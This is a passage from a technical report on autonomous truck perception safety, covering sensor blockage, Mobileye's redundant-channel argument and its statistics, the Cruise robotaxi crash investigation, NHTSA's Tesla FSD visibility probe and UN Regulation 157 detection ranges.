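| The 30 degrees furthest to the right | 300 m | Over 75 mph | 61 mph |
| A quarter of the points, spread evenly | 260 m | Over 75 mph | 56 mph |
| The middle 30 degrees | 120 m | 54 mph | 36 mph |

The second row applies if recognising a car takes a fixed number of points, in which case the range falls in proportion to the square root of the share of points remaining.

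Washing is the first step in every case. A needless wash uses a little fluid and briefly disturbs the view, so even a 9% probability of dirt can justify one. Slowing sharply or stopping on a shoulder creates its own risks, so it requires stronger evidence.

If the right edge is blocked, the truck can stay in its lane at normal speed. In the lane to the right, the lidar misses only a stretch between about 2 and 6 m ahead of it. Another sensor has to cover that stretch before the truck changes lanes or pulls over.

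Losing the middle is far more serious, because 30 degrees spans about 90 m at a distance of 170 m, enough to hide the whole highway. On a dry road, the truck still has a few seconds to respond. If the lidar worked normally until the splash, it had already checked the road for stopped vehicles out to 300 m. The truck needs 170 m to stop from 65 mph, so it can travel another 130 m, or 4.5 seconds, before it must brake to stop within the checked stretch. Slowing gently to 54 mph at 1.5 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds. The truck should start slowing during the wash and speed up again if the wash works. Meanwhile, the cameras and radar have to detect anything that has moved into the lane since the splash.

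On a wet road, a truck already driving at the 61 mph limit has no such reserve. Slowing to 36 mph at the same gentle rate takes over 7 seconds, and the truck is going too fast for its remaining sensors throughout. It would have to brake harder, as far as the wet surface and the traffic behind allow, or keep a larger margin whenever spray is likely. If the mud had built up gradually, the lidar's range would have been shrinking before anyone noticed, so the truck would have less reserve on a dry road too.

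If washing fails, the truck can continue at the lower speed as long as the other sensors stay clean. It should look for a place to stop if the blockage spreads or the same dirt starts to affect the cameras. It should not wait until its range falls to 50 m, because it would then have to drive so slowly that other traffic could hit it from behind, and it might no longer have the side view it needs to reach the shoulder.

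## Mobileye's case for two independent sensing channels

When mud covers a truck's lidar, the truck has to rely on its cameras and radar. Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that the remaining sensors are a true backup only if the vehicle can drive with them alone. It therefore divides the sensors of its self-driving cars into two channels, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each with its own perception software.

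Amnon Shashua (2018), Mobileye's chief executive, made an early version of the argument in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*, days after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He wrote that fusing the sensors is "good for comfort of driving but is bad for safety".

### The argument step by step

1. Each channel detects everything that matters and builds a full model of the surroundings. To make sure of this, Mobileye ran two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar, as described in Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020).
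2. The channels use different physical principles, so their misses are nearly independent.
3. The vehicle overlooks a critical object only if both channels miss it. Mobileye calculates this probability by multiplying the two channels' individual probabilities.
4. Two moderately reliable channels therefore make a very reliable system. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives an example in which each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, so both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours.
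5. The company can validate each channel separately. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the data needed at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensor data first.

A failure here means a perception error that would lead to a crash, so overlooking a car parked 50 m from the road doesn't count.

Weast argues that mud on the front camera could make a fused system's single model of the surroundings unreliable, and that every software update would restart the enormous validation effort. The objection about mud applies to BEVFusion, but much less to MoME and other detectors built to work when a sensor is missing.

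The camera-only detector's results in TruckDrive suggest that the first step is already difficult for a truck. If a camera channel rarely recognises a stopped car at 170 m, the combined miss rate at that distance is little better than that of radar and lidar alone. Mobileye's cameras may do far better, but its evidence consists of demonstrations that don't establish a failure rate, such as a video of a car with both channels driving through Jerusalem at night.

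Weast's example also leaves out how long a failure lasts. If each channel fails λ times per hour and stays down for d hours, their failures overlap about 2λ²d times per hour. If each failure lasts 1 second, both channels are down together about once in 180 billion hours. If mud disables a channel for 10 hours at a time, this happens about once in 5 million hours. Two channels therefore protect a truck much better if it can clean its sensors or stop soon after losing one channel.

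### When 5% of misses share a cause

Suppose each channel misses one critical object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel miss the object too. Reliability engineers call this share β and use it in the beta-factor model:

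p_both = β·p + [(1 − β)·p]²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second is (0.95 × 0.001)², or 0.9 in a million. Their sum is about 51 in a million.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects missed by both channels, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

Improving the detectors may barely reduce the rate at which both channels miss an object. If engineers eliminate 90% of the misses that affect only one channel but none of the shared ones, that rate falls from 51 to 50 in a million.

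Mobileye's researchers allowed for some dependence in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They proposed a majority vote among three subsystems, each with a miss rate of at most p. They showed that the vote's miss rate is at most 3cp² if any two subsystems miss together no more than c times as often as they would if they were independent. In the 5% example, c is 51. The argument therefore holds with some dependence, but only if the company can show that c is small.

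Channels can also miss the same objects without any shared fault, because some objects are harder for both to detect. Suppose 1% of stopped cars are mostly hidden, and each channel misses 9% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. Each channel still misses about one car in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent for any given car, both channels miss 0.81% of the hidden cars (9% × 9%), or about 81 of every million stopped cars.

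### Common causes and how to reduce them

Shashua compares the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. But both phones stop working if their owner falls into a lake. Common-cause failures of a truck's sensors fall into several types:

| Type | Example | Does mounting sensors apart help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor blockage | Mud covers a camera and a lidar on the same pod | Yes, if one splash can't reach both | Separate nozzles and cleaning fluid |
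| Hardware | A shared power supply or connector fails | No | Separate supplies, wiring and computers |
| Air | Spray weakens both cameras and lidar | Very little | Radar, lower speed |
| Occlusion | A lorry hides a stopped car | Only if one position can see past the lorry | An earlier detection, data from another vehicle |
| Software | Both detectors learned from the same faulty labels | No | Separate training data and tools |

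Kodiak's pods separate sensors by location, whereas Mobileye separates them by type. Each pod holds all three sensor types, so one splash could disable the types used by both of Mobileye's channels on that side of the truck, but not on the other. Mobileye's division protects better against a problem that affects every camera, such as low sun. A truck can have both kinds of protection if each channel has sensors on both sides of the cab and its own power supply.

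Faults can also combine. Possenti and colleagues describe a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. They also say a loss of synchronisation can contribute to duplicate objects in both camera and radar data, so a shared clock could be another common cause of faults in both sensors.

A low average failure rate doesn't excuse a known weakness. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long time between failures critical but not sufficient, and also require developers to eliminate unreasonable risks. By that standard, a single power supply for both channels would be hard to defend even if it rarely failed.

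### How often do cameras and lidar miss the same objects?

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. If the two detectors missed objects independently, the share missed by both would equal the product of their individual miss rates.

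| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 50.6% | 29.3% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| All within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

When the lidar detector missed a car, the camera detector also missed it 81% of the time, compared with 43% for cars in general. Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are hard for both to detect, but both detectors also missed the same car more often than predicted within each distance band.

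These figures probably overstate the problem for a commercial system. The test counts a badly placed box as a miss, includes many objects that don't affect driving, and uses neither radar nor tracking. But it shows that using different sensors isn't enough to make their misses independent.

Separate software doesn't guarantee independence either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. The correlation was 0.71 when the networks shared training data and about 0.58 when they didn't. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. In another test, five networks viewed 3D digits from different angles, and the average correlation fell to 0.24.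 These are toy problems, but they suggest that different views of an object help more than different software.

### The case for fusing the data

Separate channels can discard evidence that would be convincing if combined. Suppose the visible half of a stopped car produces a faint shape in the camera image and a few lidar points. The shape is 50 times as likely to appear if a car is there as if the lane is empty, and the lidar points are 40 times as likely. If the initial probability of a stopped car is 1 in 1,000, the camera evidence alone raises it to about 5% and the lidar evidence alone to about 4%, so neither channel would report a car. The combined evidence is 50 × 40 = 2,000 times as likely if a car is there, which raises the probability to 67%.

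The multiplication assumes that the two false clues would appear independently in an empty lane. If a metal plate on the road could cause both, the combined evidence is weaker. So fusion also depends on a kind of independence, although its benefit doesn't require a claim of one miss in a million.

Cao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much earlier fusion helps. Their lidar-only detector had a mean average precision of 65.5%. Combining finished camera and lidar detections gave 66.7%, while four detectors that fuse the data earlier scored between 67.3% and 72.1%. Those detectors also differ in other ways, so earlier fusion may not account for the whole gap.

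### When the channels disagree

The low joint miss rate applies only if the truck brakes whenever either channel reports an object. If the truck waits for both to agree, a miss by either one prevents braking. But braking on either report also means braking for the false alarms of both channels. The table assumes that each channel misses one object in 1,000 and reports a false object on one in 1,000 empty stretches of road, with all errors independent.

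| The truck brakes if | Missed objects per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an object | 1 | 2,000 |
| Both of two channels report it | 2,000 | 1 |
| Any of three channels reports it | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three channels report it | 3 | 3 |

Weast considers false alarms mainly a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. That condition matters a great deal for a truck, because a following driver can't see past the trailer and may be too close to stop. Shashua has acknowledged that a system with three sensors brakes unnecessarily three times as often if it acts on any single one, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*.

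Mobileye uses a system called Primary-Guardian-Fallback to resolve disagreements. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, Mobileye describes it as a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar. Other decisions, such as where the lane is, may have no majority because three systems can give three different answers. In that case, the primary system proposes a lane and the guardian checks it. If the guardian rejects it, the vehicle uses the fallback system's lane.

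The result is wrong only if two systems fail:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The guardian rejects a correct primary and the fallback is wrong.
- The guardian correctly rejects the primary but the fallback is also wrong.

If each system fails with a probability of at most ε, the total probability of failure is at most about 3ε², the same as for a majority vote. Mobileye's slides give independence as a condition of this result.

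The vote reduces false alarms, but it makes any failure that radar and lidar share more dangerous. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that both can miss a stationary object because their software sometimes has difficulty separating it from the background. If that happens with the stopped car in the highway scene, the camera detects the car but is outvoted two to one. In a two-channel system that brakes when either channel detects an object, the camera's detection would have been enough.

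Werling and colleagues describe how BMW combined fusion with separate channels in its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A "comfort channel" that fuses all the sensors normally drives the car. Separate camera, radar and lidar channels check that the car keeps a safe distance, and if at least two detect that it doesn't, the car switches to a safe fallback path. The comfort channel can therefore slow down for a half-hidden car on weak evidence, without needing two of the separate channels to agree. A truck could use the same arrangement, but its separate channels would need a much longer range than BMW's do in a traffic jam.

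Other designs mix the two approaches. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a monitor that excludes inconsistent perception models before fusion, with a separate non-AI path as a fallback. Another option is to fuse a safety channel's estimate of free space into the main model. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that this reduces sensitivity to false alarms, but warns that engineers may develop the two channels together, which would weaken their independence.

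### Fields of view that only partly overlap

Mobileye's calculation also requires both channels to cover the same objects. On a truck, the cameras may cover an area beside the trailer that lidar doesn't, and only cameras can read signs. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) analyze such systems in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, where they introduce the term "incomplete redundancy". They propose making each sensor responsible for part of the information and then showing that the parts together meet the safety requirement.

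Even a small gap in the overlap between the channels can greatly raise the miss rate. Suppose both channels cover 90% of critical objects and only one covers the other 10%. If each channel independently misses one in 1,000 of the objects it covers, the system misses one in a million of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second. That averages about 101 misses per million objects, almost all of them among the 10% that only one channel covers.

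The overlap also changes with the weather. Lidar might detect a stopped car at 170 m on a clear day but not in fog. Cassel and colleagues discuss using contracts to handle such changes. For example, a lidar's contract could guarantee that it detects a car at 200 m in dry air and 80 m in fog. The truck would then have to drive more slowly whenever the detection ranges still guaranteed were shorter than its stopping distance.

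### The rule of three

Suppose engineers run 300 independent tests and the system passes them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore support only a failure rate below about 1%. In general, after n tests without a failure:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. With one failure in 300 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

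The same rule explains Mobileye's validation figures. It takes 30,000 hours of driving without a failure to support a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, and 300 million hours to support a rate of one in 100 million. Testing the channels separately avoids the 300 million hours only if they fail independently, and establishing that also takes a lot of driving.

If one channel misses an object in one of every 1,000 encounters, engineers need about 300,000 encounters to collect 300 misses. If the other channel detected the object in all 300 cases, the rule supports a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of the objects the first channel misses, so the joint rate is below 10 in a million. But 300,000 encounters without a joint miss would support the same limit directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach this conclusion with a more general calculation. Engineers can save some effort by deliberately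 causing known shared failures, for example by spraying mud over a whole pod, but this doesn't reveal causes they haven't thought of.

Very small correlations between sensor errors also increase the amount of testing needed. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how long to test each of three identical sensors to show that their majority vote fails less than once in 10 million hours. Each sensor would need 40 hours of testing if errors are independent, about 5,900 hours if their correlation is 0.0001, and 19.2 million hours if the sensors always fail together. The 40-hour figure is optimistic because it treats each 0.05-second measurement cycle as a new trial. If errors last a second, the same method gives about 175 hours.

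Tests are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next. At 20 frames a second, 300 frames cover 15 seconds and may all show the same stopped car through the same dirt on the same lens, so they are closer to one test than to 300. Better tests use different cars, places, days and patterns of dirt. Aurora runs dozens of fault-injection tests a day, but they would count for much less if they repeated the same few faults. Engineers should also decide the number of tests in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good biases the estimate.

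Representative tests include conditions in the proportions the truck will encounter. Berk and colleagues divide the test hours by weather, so if it rains 15% of the time, 15% of the hours are in rain. For rare situations, BMW's framework similarly uses data from customers' cars to choose the speeds, angles and positions for staged encounters.

Engineers can still learn little about the most dangerous conditions from an overall result. If only 15 of 300 successful tests combined a half-hidden car with a dirty sensor, those 15 tests support a failure rate below about 18% for that combination. Engineers would need 300 successful tests of that combination to support a limit of 1%.

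## Two investigations of cars: Cruise's partly visible pedestrian and Tesla's obscured cameras

Engineers can only test for failures they have thought of, and crash investigations can reveal others. Public records from two US investigations of cars describe what an automated system perceived before a crash and how it responded. One concerns a driverless Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The other concerns how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system, performs in glare, fog and dust. Trucks have longer stopping distances and larger blind areas than these cars, but their software could make the same mistakes.

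### The Cruise crash

After the crash on 2 October 2023, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports but redacted parts of Exponent's. Exponent relied on Cruise for its data but could review the car's recordings frame by frame. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both reports and drew more critical conclusions.

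The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light, with the robotaxi in the right lane. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are in seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
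|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi drops its track of her. After this, it tracks and classifies her only intermittently. |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m before the robotaxi reaches the point of impact. |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
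| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop. |

### Detection and tracking

A lidar detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the software initially classified and tracked her correctly as she walked to the crossing, waited and crossed. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, so a system that only checked for broken sensors would have reported no problem.

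Even after the software lost track of the pedestrian, it braked because it still detected something in the road ahead. Aurora's Remainder Explainer is designed to provide the same kind of protection. But just before the impact, the Cruise robotaxi's own body hid all of her except her raised leg from the lidars that its collision system relied on.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. She was partly hidden, but enough of her was visible for someone watching the video to recognise a person. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, and it didn't use that evidence to keep the car still.

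Tracking had failed earlier, while she was on the Nissan. The published reports don't fully explain why, but her sudden change of speed may have contributed. She was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, so a tracker that assumed constant speed would have predicted that 0.9 seconds later she would be about 1 m from the point of impact. If the Nissan carried her at close to its own speed, she was nearly 9 m from it by then. A tracker that accepts only detections near its prediction would not have matched her to the existing track.

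The robotaxi could have slowed down without the pedestrian's exact position. A track with a large uncertainty would still have shown that an injured person was somewhere near the Nissan. Koopman argues that software shouldn't "forget" a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away.

The software also failed to anticipate the first collision. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own and didn't consider that the woman and the Nissan might collide. Better detection wouldn't have fixed this, because the software was already tracking both accurately.

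### Could the robotaxi have stopped?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid touching her. She landed in its lane at that moment, and the software sent its braking command about half a second later.

Reacting to the Nissan's collision would have given it much more room. The speeds in the timeline imply that the robotaxi travelled about 23 m between the two impacts. At 17.6 mph (7.9 m/s), a loaded truck with the delay and braking assumed in the highway scene would need:

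7.9 × 1 + 7.9² / (2 × 3) = 18 m

Even the truck would therefore have stopped about 5 m short of her. Exponent still concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own limit of 0.78 seconds, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the impacts. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in that time without braking, so a driver who responded in 2 seconds would have stopped in time, after about 20 m. One who took 3 seconds would have needed 28 m and hit her.

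Koopman criticises the robotaxi's behaviour even before the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but he considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's requirement to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A lower speed would also have left more room when she ended up back in its lane.

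### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop and stay there, or pull over to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on where the car had been hit. The collision system determined this from the most recent tracking data, which didn't match the woman's real position, so it recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one and triggered the pullover.

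When choosing its response to the collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so its failure to classify the woman made no difference at this stage. It had no similar safeguard for uncertainty about where she was. If it had kept several possible positions, as Kodiak says its tracker does, the car could have stayed still until the software had ruled out a person in front of or under it.

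A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. It set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping, which gave the company's remote staff no chance to intervene. They connected to the car while it was pulling over.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The software detected that the wheels were rotating differently and stopped the car, but it still hadn't detected that someone was underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, as Koopman cites it, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Exponent judged this stage much more harshly than the initial collision. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

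### The recall

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 copies of its driverless software. The report describes the defect as a risk that the car would pull over instead of staying put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision system and said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash.

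Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%. A truck developer with a few hundred thousand driverless miles could easily have a similar defect and no sign of it in its road record.

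The recall dealt with the decision to move again, not with the lost track or the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) describes the agency's review of 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and the cars had taken avoiding action in all five. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. It did not say whether the cars had been cautious enough.

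### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Unlike Cruise's robotaxi, a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) has a driver who is responsible for monitoring the system and taking over. NHTSA's investigation therefore concerns whether the car detects that its cameras are performing badly and warns the driver in time.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded camera data. NHTSA started investigating in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that one of them killed a pedestrian.

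| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | The same 9, plus 6 incidents still to analyse |

One person died and one was injured in the nine crashes. Electrek (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave the company until 23 September to complete eight of its answers. When the memo was issued, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

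NHTSA reported in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Glare may prevent a camera from detecting the car ahead, but software that recognises the glare can still slow the car or ask the driver to take over. The defect NHTSA alleges is that Tesla's system fails to detect the problem and warn the driver. The agency hasn't concluded that driving with cameras alone is a defect, or that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

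The crash count doesn't measure how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because it doesn't include how far the cars drove in those conditions. Tesla also told NHTSA that it couldn't consistently identify all relevant crashes because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### Glare, fog and dust are not dirt on the lens

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as bright light or material in the air, that the vehicle can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It lists wipers as a remedy for ordinary rain, headlights for darkness, and exposure adjustments for some bright light.

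Mud on a lens, by contrast, is a sensor blockage the vehicle may be able to wash off. A truck with several sensor types might keep its normal speed in glare, which mainly affects cameras, but have to slow down in fog or dust, which weaken lidar too.

NHTSA has asked Tesla about a December 2024 update that changed how FSD handles camera cleaning and blockages. But the investigation is about glare, fog and dust, so its findings are limited evidence of whether FSD recognises a muddy lens. Software for detecting dirt could work well on mud and still miss glare, or the reverse.

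### How early does a warning have to come?

A driver needs time to respond and then to brake. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the minimum warning time before the vehicle would reach a stationary hazard:

warning time = t + v/(2a)

In Exponent's review of research on human drivers, the response time t is up to about 1.5 seconds for most drivers when a clear hazard appears directly ahead. At 65 mph, the driver of a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs at least 3.6 seconds of warning, and the driver of a loaded truck that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 6.3 seconds. If the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, these figures rise to 5.1 and 7.8 seconds. A warning immediately before a crash is therefore too late for either vehicle.

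The driver also has to notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to respond. A silent yellow message may make false alarms less annoying, but a driver watching the road could easily miss it. The same fog or glare may also make it hard for the driver to see.

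A driverless truck has no one to warn, so its software has to slow the truck to suit the sensors' remaining range. NHTSA has asked Tesla for figures on that range, including FSD's maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage.

### Tesla's response

Tesla started developing an update to its degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. By that analysis, the update would not have addressed the other six, even if it works as intended. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

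Tesla has been more confident in public. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results on photon counting and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Better processing may recover detail that an ordinary image loses in bright light, but it can't recover light blocked by thick fog.

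The agency has also requested all material related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already submitted. It considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The title suggests that Tesla found some advantage in radar, but without the contents we cannot tell how large that advantage was or whether later camera software removed it.

### A person close to a truck

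A truck's cab can hide a person over a larger area than the robotaxi's body did. For example, a sensor on a cab roof might be 3 m above the road and 2 m behind the front edge of a bonnet 1.8 m high. Its line of sight over the bonnet drops 0.6 m for every metre forward, so someone lying on the road, 0.3 m high, is completely hidden within 2.5 m of the front. On a car with a sensor 1.9 m above the road and 2 m behind a bonnet edge 0.9 m high, the same person is completely hidden only within 1.2 m.

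Low-mounted sensors can cover this area, and TruckDrive's test truck carried lidars for the space close to the vehicle. The trailer hides more areas, especially in a tight turn. A person could also end up under the trailer, many metres behind the cab's sensors. Those sensors might then be unobstructed and show a clear road ahead.

The wheel slip that eventually stopped the robotaxi would be a poor safeguard on a truck. A loaded truck can weigh around 20 times as much as a small car, so a person's resistance would affect its movement much less. The truck's software would need to keep a record that someone had been close by before the collision, and treat its sensors losing track of that person as a reason to stay still.

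On a city street, the truck should normally stay where it is after an unexplained impact until someone has checked around and under it. On a highway, stopping in a lane also endangers the traffic behind. Aurora prefers that its trucks reach a safer stopping place, which makes sense after a sensor fault but not if a person may be underneath. The software must therefore distinguish a sensor fault from a possible collision before it selects a fallback manoeuvre.

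Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* covers an earlier fault that could make its cars' software mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as tractor-trailers. A self-driving truck constantly encounters tractor-trailers on the highway, so its software needs to predict their movement even when only part of one is visible.

### The debate over a camera-only Tesla Semi

In July 2026, Musk said Tesla expected to have a self-driving version of its electric truck, the Semi, by late 2026 or early 2027. In *Tesla Wants a Self-Driving Semi. Are Cameras Enough?*, Lockridge (2026) asks whether the approach Tesla uses in its cars would work in an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck at highway speed.

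The basic argument for cameras is that people drive trucks mainly by sight. Using only cameras also avoids conflicting readings from cameras and radar. Tesla can also draw on a large amount of driving. In a post that NHTSA cites, the company said its cars worldwide covered half a million miles every 3.5 minutes.

Most of that experience doesn't transfer directly to a truck, which has to recognise a stopped car from much further away. Careful human drivers also slow down when they can't see well, so the comparison with human sight only works if the software slows down too.

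The main argument against relying on cameras is that low sun can blind all the forward-facing ones at once, while radar and lidar could still detect a vehicle ahead. Radar and lidar also measure distance directly, and misjudged distance was the main weakness of camera-only detection in TruckDrive.

However, TruckDrive didn't test Tesla's software, and a company with better cameras, more computing power and far more training data might do much better. The results show that detecting distant objects with cameras is difficult, but they don't prove that a camera-only truck is impossible.

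Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi provides only limited evidence for the Semi. Tesla started commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, an inquiry that doesn't concern the cameras (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). At 35 mph, a car with a 1-second delay and braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 33 m, compared with 170 m for the loaded truck at 65 mph. A camera system could therefore be good enough for city driving but not for highway freight.

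A camera-only truck could be safe in fog if it reliably measured its reduced range and slowed down. Tesla would therefore need to show how far the Semi can recognise a stopped vehicle in each condition, and how reliably it detects when that distance shrinks.

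## UN rules on sensor blockage in automated vehicles

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla can sell a car with a camera-based driving system without first showing a regulator how far away the system can recognise a stopped vehicle. The EU and Japan, among others, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before it goes on sale. WP.29, a United Nations forum for vehicle standards, writes many of the regulations that these authorities apply.

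### Regulation No. 157 and its detection ranges

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has applied to trucks since 22 June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but only vehicles that can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place may exceed 60 km/h. A driver has to stay in the seat, ready to take over, so the regulation doesn't cover driverless trucks.

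The manufacturer has to declare a forward detection range, which is the distance at which the system reliably recognises a target and can act on it, after allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. The manufacturer therefore can't just declare a lidar's maximum range. The table compares some of the minimum ranges with the stopping distance of a loaded truck that brakes at 3 m/s² after a 1-second delay.

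| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Truck's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 46 m | 63 m |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 60 m | 105 m |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 90 m | 156 m |
| 130 km/h (81 mph) | 150 m | 253 m |

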